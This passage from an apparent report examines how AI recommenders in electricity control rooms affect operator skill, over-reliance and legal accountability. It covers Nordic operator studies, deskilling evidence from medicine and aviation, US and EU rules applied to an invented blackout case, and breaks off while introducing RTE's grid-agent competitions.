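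eGridGPT's designers would keep a log that marks whether each outcome came from the software or the operator. Such a log can show who approved an action, but not whether they checked it first.

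## Swedish control rooms: what automation does to operators' skill

Operators need skill to catch a bad recommendation, and they build that skill by solving problems without recommendations. Signe Svensson, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, has asked control room staff in the Nordic countries how automation is changing their work. Many expect to become observers, and some fear that they will lose the ability to take over. These are expectations, and few studies have measured skill loss among grid operators. The best measurements of such loss come from studies of doctors and airline pilots.

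### What Nordic operators reported

*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) describes two studies. The first used hour-long interviews with 18 people from grid transmission, hydropower and nuclear power. Nine had worked as operators, and eight were researchers or specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology. In the second, 15 operators at Nordic TSOs filled in a questionnaire. The response rate is unknown because the companies keep the number of their operators confidential. Both groups are small. Much of the automation these operators knew was software for balancing and capacity calculations, so applying their experience to AI recommenters requires some caution.

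Wind power had made supply harder to predict, and the Nordic market was moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. Operators used to order most reserve power by telephone, but a new system can activate it automatically. One balancing engineer wrote that everything would have to be automated, because nobody could repeat the manual steps every 15 minutes. Analysts who calculate how much power the grid can carry had new tools, tasks and daily meetings, while the engineers who carry out switching reported no change.

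A hydropower interviewee said that operators' work had shifted from monitoring to action over the past ten to twenty years, because a more volatile grid needs more balancing. Svensson found the same trend in grid transmission but expects automation to reverse it. Operators would also make decisions earlier. For example, an operator who now phones a power station to raise its output might instead check the forecast that the software will use, then watch the software order the reserve.

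The questionnaire shows support for automation alongside irritation with existing tools. Converted from percentages, the 15 answers were:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated tools will become common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Current tools improve my performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
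| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Operators complained of bugs and of new systems introduced without proper training. Even so, some would like to check less. One analyst wrote that staff double-check everything and would prefer to calculate once and trust the process. This would save time if the process is reliable, but it would also give operators fewer chances to work through the numbers themselves.

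Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, analysed 16 of the same interviews. Eleven interviewees thought more automation could turn operators into observers, and six raised concerns about preserving skills. Only three of the 16 worked in grid transmission, so the counts mostly reflect opinion in nuclear power. Svensson, Osvalder and Borell also report, in *Teamwork in the Future Control Room*, that researchers and human factors experts imagined more radical changes to teamwork than people close to daily operations did.

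Two of the grid interviewees said that operators often analyse incoming data separately and hold a short meeting if they disagree. Interviewees hoped that better decision support would remove these differences. That could speed up decisions, but operators would have less practice in forming a judgement and defending it to a colleague.

### Three kinds of loss

An experienced operator's skill can fade through lack of use. One analyst asked whether staff would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to work without automation. Anderson and colleagues describe operators using simple tests to check their displays, such as whether the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out. An operator who stops making these checks may become slower at them, even if they still know the manual by heart.

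A new operator may never acquire the skill. A grid interviewee told Svensson that much training now happens on the job, because operators still make the decisions. If a computer made them, the company would have to provide that experience another way. A refresher course cannot restore a skill that an operator never learned, and managers may overlook the gap while experienced colleagues still work the same shift.

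Operators who are out of the loop can also lose track of the grid's current state within hours. An expert who has let software balance the grid all night may not know how much reserve is left, even though their skills are unchanged. This operator would gain little from training and more from a display of what the software has done, or a few minutes with a colleague who has followed events.

Automation also requires new skills. One Nordic operator gave fixing bugs and understanding exactly how the algorithms work as examples, but doubted that operators wanted to learn these skills. Such skills could help someone diagnose a faulty recommender, but they do not replace knowing which line to switch.

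### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people, who must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than routine work does. But operators used to practise by doing the routine work, which is now automated.

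Bainbridge recognised all three losses. Experienced operators who only monitor may lose their expertise. The automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and later generations would lack that background. Operators also needed time to work out what the process was doing before they could control it. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene.

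The argument does not prove that automation makes a grid less safe. A recommender might prevent so many emergencies that customers are better off even if operators handle the rest less well. It might also be good at the hard cases. Bainbridge's concern is strongest where the tool fails in the same conditions that people find difficult, such as a storm unlike any in its training data.

A recommender also leaves operators more opportunity to practise than full automation does, since they still see the problem and approve the action. They get that practice by working out a plan before reading the recommendation, and may get very little if they read it first.

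### An example: how often operators would practise

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a control room faces 24 severe contingencies a year and divides them equally among six operators, so each solves four. If a recommender handles 90% of them, and operators accept its plans without working out their own, each operator solves only one every two and a half years.

| Share handled by the recommender | Solved unaided per operator each year | Average gap | Chance of none in the first two years |
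|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 months | Under 0.1% |
| 75% | 1 | 1 year | 14% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 45% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 5 years | 67% |

The last column assumes that events occur independently and at random. If an operator can expect m events in a period, the chance of having none is e⁻ᵐ. At 90%, m is 0.8 over two years and e⁻⁰·⁸ is 0.45, so almost half of new operators would finish their second year without solving a severe contingency by themselves. Real emergencies often cluster, for example during storms, which would make long gaps more common.

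If the recommender solves 95% of cases instead of 90%, operators get half as much practice. The remaining cases are also likely to be harder than average, because the tool could not solve them. A company could easily restore the number of cases with a four-scenario simulator session every three months, which would give each operator 16 a year. However, simulated cases may not prepare operators for real ones.

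### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648).

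The study did not compare these doctors with a group that never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone. The doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research.

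A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
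|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the Polish study was equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely for these doctors, though it cannot exclude a smaller one. The two studies also counted different growths.

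Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore disappear once people have worked without the tool for a while. Even a temporary loss would matter in a control room, because an operator whose recommender fails in the middle of a shift has, like the Polish doctors, still been using AI, and has no time to readjust.

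The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but almost none of their improvement remained after AI was removed when the researchers adjusted for who performed each examination (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). Three of these seven doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect in either direction.

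Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against the tool's benefit while it is working. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A patient examined with AI could be better off even if the doctor's unaided skill had declined. A network company faces the same trade-off, but it cannot postpone an emergency when the software is down.

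### Pilots flying by hand

Airline pilots have used automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 with different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

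In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But the study compared different groups of pilots at one point in time, and long-haul pilots would land less often even without automation, so the results are better evidence about lack of practice than about automation.

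Grid operators do little that resembles steering an aircraft by hand. Their work is closer to the mental tasks that pilots struggled with in the 747 simulator, so the reassuring result about hand control may not apply to them. This is an inference from pilots to grid operators. To test it, researchers would need to have operators solve problems without help before they start using a recommender, and again a year or two later.

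### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Simulator drills are the most obvious remedy. De Oliveira and colleagues summarise a training design that connects two simulators, one for the grid's steady state and one for its rapid changes after a disturbance, so that trainees can follow a procedure and see whether the grid stays stable. Their summary of how Great Britain's operators managed Storm Éowyn also stresses simulator preparation. Neither account compares operators who did the drills with operators who did not.

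Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, yet those in the 747 experiment still struggled with mental tasks. The content of a drill may therefore matter more than its frequency. A useful drill for grid operators might begin with a missing or wrong recommendation and require them to diagnose the problem before any switching. One Nordic operator also asked for a training room with the same layout as the real control room. Bainbridge argued that all such training is limited because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, although people can practise general methods of finding one.

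Working some shifts without the tool would give operators real practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. But the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced (648 of 1,382), and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Grid companies would probably schedule manual work on quiet days, when operators would meet few hard cases. Manual balancing may also become impossible with 15-minute trading periods.

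Some designers hope that operators will learn from using the tools. The Norwegian trial gives little support for this, but its software only marked growths on a screen and was not designed to teach. A recommender could prompt the operator to enter a plan first, then show how its own plan differs and what each would do to line loadings. Nobody appears to have tested whether grid operators who use such a tool become better at working without it.

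Another option is to teach people about AI's weaknesses. In PNNL's experiment, a few hours of studying a program's errors helped experts predict when it would be wrong. But knowing that a tool makes mistakes does not teach someone to solve the case without it, and Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

### Could AI make operators more skilled?

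AI might also make operators better trained. They now learn from what happens on their shifts and from the scenarios instructors have time to write. AI could produce hundreds of variations on one event, such as a line failure at night, in high wind or with a false breaker reading, and give each operator more practice with the kinds they handle badly. An operator who now faces four severe contingencies a year could practise on 50. This proposal has no test results from control rooms.

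The board game Go provides some support. Professionals study with AI programs but compete without them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of their decisions improved significantly after AI surpassed the best human players. Memorised moves may explain part of the improvement, but the result shows that skill can grow alongside a superior machine when people study with it and then have to perform alone.

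Go has complete and fixed rules, so a practice game works the same way as a real one, but a simulated grid is only as accurate as its model. In 2003, MISO's model still included lines that had already tripped. If an AI-built scenario shows voltage recovering after an action that would cause a collapse on the real grid, practising on it will make operators worse. Before using such scenarios, a network company could run the simulator on recorded disturbances and check that it reproduces the measured voltages and flows.

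## Legal responsibility for AI-advised decisions in the United States and Europe

When an operator follows bad advice from an AI recommender, the operator, the network company, the software supplier and the regulator may each be held responsible. In the United States and the European Union, the law puts most of the responsibility on the network company. But most of the relevant rules are older than AI recommenders, and the EU's AI Act may not cover a typical one. There appears to be no published ruling on a blackout that followed AI advice, so this section mostly applies general rules to a hypothetical case.

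### A switching action that goes wrong

Suppose a line carries 108 megawatts, 8 more than its limit, and the operator has 15 minutes to correct this. A recommender, which the company bought from an outside supplier, proposes opening a busbar coupler at a nearby substation. That would shift 20 megawatts to a second line. All figures are in megawatts:

| Line | Flow before | Flow after | Limit in the recommender | Real limit |
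|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 108 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 70 | 90 | 100 | 80 |

The recommender calculated that the second line would reach 90% of its limit. But that morning the company's engineers had found a damaged joint on the line and cut its limit from 100 megawatts to 80. The recommender copies limits from the company's database only once a night, so it was still using the old limit, and the line would actually reach 112.5% of the new one.

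The operator accepts the recommendation after 40 seconds. Two minutes after the switching, the joint overheats and the line fails. With the coupler open, this line was the only supply to one district, so 40,000 customers lose power for three hours.

This is over-reliance, because the operator could have found the error. The contingency analysis used the new limit, and testing the proposal with it would have taken three minutes. But the supplier and the company made mistakes too. The supplier designed the nightly copying and mentioned it only in an appendix to the manual. The company gave its operators an hour of training on the tool, and its managers tracked how fast operators cleared overloads but not whether they checked the advice.

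### Binding standards in North America

After the 2003 blackout, the US Congress made reliability standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-wide body, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. US companies have had to comply since 2007, and Canadian provinces apply the standards under their own laws. The standards generally cover equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, which would probably include both lines in the example.

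The standards place duties on companies registered with NERC. In these documents, a "Transmission Operator" is a company, and the person at the control desk is a "System Operator".

The standard TOP-001 requires the company to keep its part of the grid reliable, either by acting itself or by instructing others. A company that receives such an instruction must obey unless this is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. A software recommendation is not binding in this way, so the operator in the example was free to reject it, and the company could not excuse a violation by pointing to the software. TOP-001 also gives operators the authority to approve planned maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. If a recommender counts as such a tool, operators could refuse to let the supplier update it during a storm.

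Under PER-003, companies must staff their control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Operators pass an exam to get one and keep it through continuing training. PER-005 requires a company to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, train its operators for them and verify that each operator can do them. When a task changes, the company has six months to verify that its operators can do the new version. If a recommender changes a task, an hour's introduction might not be enough. But operators could form habits with the new tool during those six months, before anyone tests them on it.

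TOP-010 directly addresses what happened at FirstEnergy in 2003 by requiring companies to have a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed. Companies must also have procedures for handling poor data and poor analysis in their real-time assessments. The monitor would not have caught the old limit in the invented case. The rule on analysis might not have helped either if the company based its official assessment only on its contingency analysis, which had the right limit.

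### Who pays in the United States

US regulators can penalise a company for a blackout only if investigators find that it broke a standard, and the maximum penalty is then more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In September 2011, a technician at Arizona Public Service carried out the steps of a switching procedure in the wrong order. A major line tripped, other equipment overloaded, and about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico lost power. FERC and NERC found that the grid should have survived the loss of that line, but that companies had not planned and operated it to do so. Arizona Public Service settled for $3.25 million, while the neighbouring Imperial Irrigation District settled for $12 million over its failure to prepare.

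Investigators of the hypothetical case would probably also look beyond the 40 seconds. They would ask how the company passed on the new limit, what it taught operators about the recommender, and whether it had checked that they could use it.

NERC does not normally fine individual operators. It can take away an operator's certificate for wilful, gross or repeated violations or negligence, but hastily accepting one AI recommendation would be unlikely to qualify. The employer could still discipline or dismiss the operator.

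The software supplier is outside this system because it does not run any part of the grid. The company could try to recover its losses under the contract, but software contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay. The supplier would also have a stronger defence if the manual had disclosed the nightly copying, even in an appendix.

Customers may get nothing after an outage, because US utilities' terms of service often exclude liability unless the company was grossly negligent. After New York City's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain won damages from Consolidated Edison, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981 because the jury could reasonably find gross negligence. One quick click by an operator would probably be ordinary negligence. The company in the example would be more likely to be found grossly negligent if operators had complained repeatedly about old limits and managers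 had ignored them.

### NERC's white paper on AI

NERC addressed AI directly in a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* (2024). The paper is not binding, and NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring it. It distinguishes modes of operation by how much they leave to people, and says operators should have the final input. It also warns that operators may start confirming recommendations out of habit, and includes a discussion of the law.

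Whether software acts by itself or only makes recommendations affects who should answer for an error. If it switches a line by itself, the main question is who decided to allow that and how they had tested the software. If it only recommends the switch, investigators will also ask what the operator did before accepting. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame, at least in public, by keeping a person in the process who adds very little.

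In warning about habit, the white paper acknowledges a weakness in relying on the operator's final input. The operator in the example had the final input and gave it in 40 seconds. The warning deserves attention because it comes from a body with expertise in control rooms, but it is a professional judgement and does not establish how often operators confirm recommendations out of habit.

US courts may treat industry guidance, even when it is non-binding, as evidence of what a careful company would do. A customer's lawyer could use the white paper to argue that the company should have known about the risk and watched for it.

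### New York and Connecticut ask what utilities use

State regulators are at an earlier stage and are mostly still finding out where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The reports will cover what kinds of AI the utilities use and how they use it, and the Commission will use them to decide whether it needs new rules. An official called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure "a new risk category". Walton (2026) described the same order as an audit in Utility Dive's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

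Utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which put the deadline in mid-November. National Grid said it would provide the inventory, but by early December the press seems not to have covered any first filing.

The Commission would learn from an inventory that the company in the invented case had a recommender. To learn about over-reliance, it would also have to ask how often operators test recommendations and how often they reject them. The order also may not cover the state's most important control room, because the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the high-voltage grid, answers mainly to FERC.

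On 13 October 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI (announcement reproduced in Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*). They want utilities to disclose the purpose of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the rules for its use. Their request covers grid operations and outside vendors. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) notes that the petition cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. The regulator does not appear to have responded publicly.

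The question about human oversight addresses over-reliance more directly than New York's inventory does, but a company could answer it by writing that an operator approves every action. The announcement's examples concern bad forecasts. In one, recent California wildfires were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had predicted. This is evidence that AI can be badly wrong, but not that operators failed to check it.

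Regulators face mainly political consequences for weak rules. If the hypothetical blackout happened in a state whose regulator had never asked utilities about AI, an inquiry might criticise the regulator, but nobody would fine it.

### When grid AI is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In a control room, the deployer is the network company, not the individual operator. A company that develops its own recommender and puts it into service is both provider and deployer.

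Three conditions decide whether a grid system is high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- That use concerns the management and operation of electricity supply or other listed infrastructure.
- A national government has designated the company that uses it as a critical entity.

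A large TSO would probably meet the third condition, while a small local network company with the same software might not. The first condition is the difficult one. Under the definition as amended in 2026, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that a safety function means an intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. The supplier determines that purpose. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work do not have a safety function.

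The draft guidelines apply this idea to electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, software that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution or stability is high-risk, but software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not, as long as something else handles the core safety functions.

A congestion recommender falls between these examples. It is arguably outside the definition because it helps the operator find a cheap remedy, while relays and the contingency analysis protect the grid separately. But overloaded lines can damage property and injure people, so relieving them is arguably a form of protection. The second half of the definition also covers components whose failure is dangerous, whatever their purpose.

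A recommender sold as a way to reduce payments to generators would probably not be high-risk, but one sold to advise on load shedding in emergencies more likely would be. This gives suppliers a reason to describe their products as optimisation tools. If the supplier in the invented case had done so, it could have avoided the strict duties even though its product gave the same switching advice.

An AI system can fall into the high-risk category even if a person makes the decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, under the draft guidelines, only the system's intended purpose determines its category. But the human role may matter indirectly, because a supplier could argue that its product merely assists the user.

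How the AI Act is interpreted could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In *Being Accountable is Smart*, Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) criticised the scope of the Act before the amendments. One of the Act's explanatory passages describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". Volkova and colleagues pointed out that an electricity grid cannot function without voltage and frequency control, so AI that performed these tasks might escape the strict duties because it was essential. They proposed more specific rules for the energy sector. The 2026 explanation of safety functions does not mention this problem.

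The EU AI Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and European Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some conventional mathematical optimisation. GridOptions does not use a trained model, so it might not legally count as AI, which alone would put it outside the Act.

A 2017 EU regulation on transmission system operation requires TSOs to keep the grid within its security limits and to train and certify their control-room staff. A European TSO therefore could not escape responsibility for the hypothetical blackout by showing that its recommender was not high-risk.

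### Human oversight and automation bias

If the recommender is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
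- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act identifies automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations to act on, a category that includes control-room recommenders.

But awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy. An operator can know about the bias and still accept a recommendation after 40 seconds because six alarms are waiting. Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act does too little about the causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting in which people use it. They also question whether courts could enforce a duty to make people aware. The network company decides shift length and staffing, and the supplier cannot change either.

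The right to override has the same limitation. In the example, a large "reject" button would have technically met this requirement but given the operator no reason to press it. Showing the age of each line limit would have been more useful because it would have pointed to the error. Other interface changes, such as showing several options, might also have helped.

### What suppliers and users each owe

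Suppliers of high-risk systems must also manage known risks, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Their instructions must explain the circumstances that could make the system less accurate. Suppliers of grid systems can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. In the invented case, an authority could ask whether one line in an appendix was a clear enough warning that the limits might be almost a day old.

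The network company must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must inform workers before using such a system on or around them.

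An hour's training would seem inadequate under these duties. The company would have a stronger defence if it had sent every new limit to the recommender and the supplier's software had failed to load them. Its defence would be weaker if the supplier had offered hourly updates and the company had turned them off to save money.

Volkova and colleagues observe that the Act never defines accountability but promotes it through records, transparency and oversight. Suppliers and users that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act also requires quick reporting of serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It is doubtful that three hours without power would qualify, since the company restored supply.

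None of these fines compensates customers. A revised EU directive on product liability applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defect in the recommender damaged a household's appliances, the household might claim from the supplier without proving negligence. A shop whose only loss was three hours of sales could not claim under this directive.

### Open-source systems

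The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. If a university publishes an open-source recommender and a TSO installs it as a safety component under its own name, the TSO would probably become the provider, with all the duties of a supplier as well as those of a user.

The university would have far fewer duties. The Act normally requires a supplier of AI components to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information it needs. Suppliers who publish components under an open licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, such as a language model. Developers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary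 of their training data. This exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk.

Open software could therefore leave a network company with more legal responsibility than a commercial product would, but the company could inspect the code. In the invented case, its engineers might have found the nightly copying before the manual's appendix mattered. They would also have had to fix it themselves, so it is important to know who maintains an open model.

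### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The amendments delayed most of the duties relevant to a control room. They took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments, including the narrower idea of a safety function |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers for national authorities |
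| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for grid safety components and other stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice once each country has set up its authorities. For now, these authorities could do little about the invented case. The main duty that already applies is AI literacy, which originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The amendments weakened this to taking measures to support the development of that knowledge, so an hour's training might well be enough. The EU's reason was that the stricter version burdened smaller companies and did not suit every organisation.

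High-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly or a public authority uses them, according to McCann FitzGerald. A network company could therefore install a recommender in November 2027 and avoid duties that would apply to one installed a month later. The same rule might discourage the company from making a major improvement to the tool, because doing so could bring it under the Act. It is unclear whether a state-owned TSO would count as a public authority.

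### Does a signature secure accountability?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure even if they had little real control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. NERC's preference for final human input and the AI Act's oversight rules could both be read to mean that someone is accountable as long as a person approves each action, and Elish's argument explains why this may be unfair.

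One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators therefore believed the valve was closed, yet much of the blame fell on them. Another example is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft.

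Elish chose these cases from nuclear power and aviation to explain an idea, so they do not show how often the pattern it describes occurs. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies expect, and that requiring it can make a poor tool seem acceptable. That evidence concerns public administration, where decisions differ greatly from those in a control room.

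The grid's history only partly supports Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. After the 2003 and 2011 blackouts, official investigators put most of the responsibility on organisations. After a large blackout in 2008, Florida Power & Light attributed it within days to a field engineer who had disabled protective equipment. The company later paid $25 million in a settlement with FERC and NERC. The engineer had real control over what he did, so he was not a crumple zone, but the public heard about his mistake long before the company paid.

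An operator is therefore more at risk of losing a job, a certificate or a reputation than of being fined. In the invented case, the log would show the operator's name, the recommendation and when the operator accepted it. A manager could present this as the whole explanation. But it would be incomplete if the log did not record that the recommender had displayed a limit of 100 megawatts when the real one was 80, which made the advice look safe.

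### When it is fair to hold an operator responsible

Elish's argument does not mean that operators should never answer for following bad advice. The operator in the example had a working way to check the recommendation and enough time to use it. A three-minute test would have left more than 11 of the 15 minutes. Small changes to the facts would lead to a different judgement:

| Change to the invented case | Effect on responsibility |
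|---|---|
| The operator has two minutes instead of 15 | The test no longer fits, so the company must explain why it used the tool in such situations |
| The contingency analysis also has the old limit | The operator's test would have passed, so attention moves to whoever updates the limits |
| The manual does not mention the nightly copying | The supplier bears more of the blame, because the company could not warn its operators |
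| Operators had already reported old limits to a manager | The company bears more, because it knew and did not act |
| The operator had read about the damaged joint an hour earlier | The operator bears more, because the warning was already known |

The reply to Elish is that a company can make an operator's approval meaningful by giving operators clear authority to reject a recommendation and choose a more expensive remedy without having to justify the cost during the emergency. The standards already support this, but a bonus for low costs or fast responses could discourage operators from using that authority.

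A company can also make sure operators have time to check the tool's recommendations. One test takes three minutes, so five overloads during a storm would take up all 15 minutes available. The company could have a second operator run the tests on such days, or prepare plans in advance. If neither is possible, it should accept that the operator is relying on the tool and take responsibility for that itself.

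Finally, it can keep records of each recommendation, the age of the data behind it, the other displays the operator opened and the number of alarms waiting at the time. The records should cover ordinary days as well, because an investigator needs to know whether 40 seconds was unusual or normal in that control room. The AI Act requires users to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which may be too short, since the first settlements over the 2011 blackout came almost three years after it.

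Records can also encourage over-reliance if managers read them only when an operator has rejected advice. Reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations, including ones that turned out well, would reduce this. But operators who know the company counts the displays they open may open some without reading them.

European aviation law offers a model in its principle of "just culture". Organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions that match their training and experience, but need not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. If grid companies followed the same rule, an operator who accepted AI advice as quickly as everyone else on the shift would get better training, and the company would have to explain why nobody had noticed the habit. An operator who knowingly skipped a compulsory test despite having time to do it could still face discipline.

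## Learning to Run a Power Network: public tests of grid AI

A network company needs to know where a recommender fails before it can teach operators when to distrust it. RTE, the French transmission system operator, has opened part of the search for these failures to outsiders through a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Teams submit agents, which are programs that monitor a simulated grid and choose actions on their own. In 2021 RTE addressed over-reliance directly by also requiring agents to warn a human operator before they failed. A formula stood in for the operator, so the results are evidence of how the software performs but not of how people respond to it.

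### One step of the task

The competitions use Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator. Time advances in steps of five minutes, and a scenario usually lasts a week, or 2,016 steps. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe what happens in each step:

1. The agent observes the flow on every line, the power produced and consumed at each point, and any lines that are out of service.
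2. It does nothing or chooses an action, such as switching a line, rearranging a substation or changing a power station's output. It can simulate the action on the present grid first.
3. Grid2Op checks that the action is allowed (an agent may rearrange only one substation per step, for example), applies it and recalculates the flows.
4. A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects, and others may follow. If any customers lose power, the scenario ends in failure. Otherwise the next step begins.

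The 2021 competition used about a third of the 118-bus grid on which PNNL tested ACAT. This small grid still had more than 70,000 possible switching actions. Many agents learn to choose among them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and gradually favours those that score better.

A second program, the opponent, disconnects one of ten lines about once a day, at random times and for two to eight hours. It picks heavily loaded lines more often. The agents are not told in advance when an attack will come, and the attack times are the same for every agent. The operational score combines the costs of energy losses, changes to generation and blackouts.

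### A budget for the operator's attention

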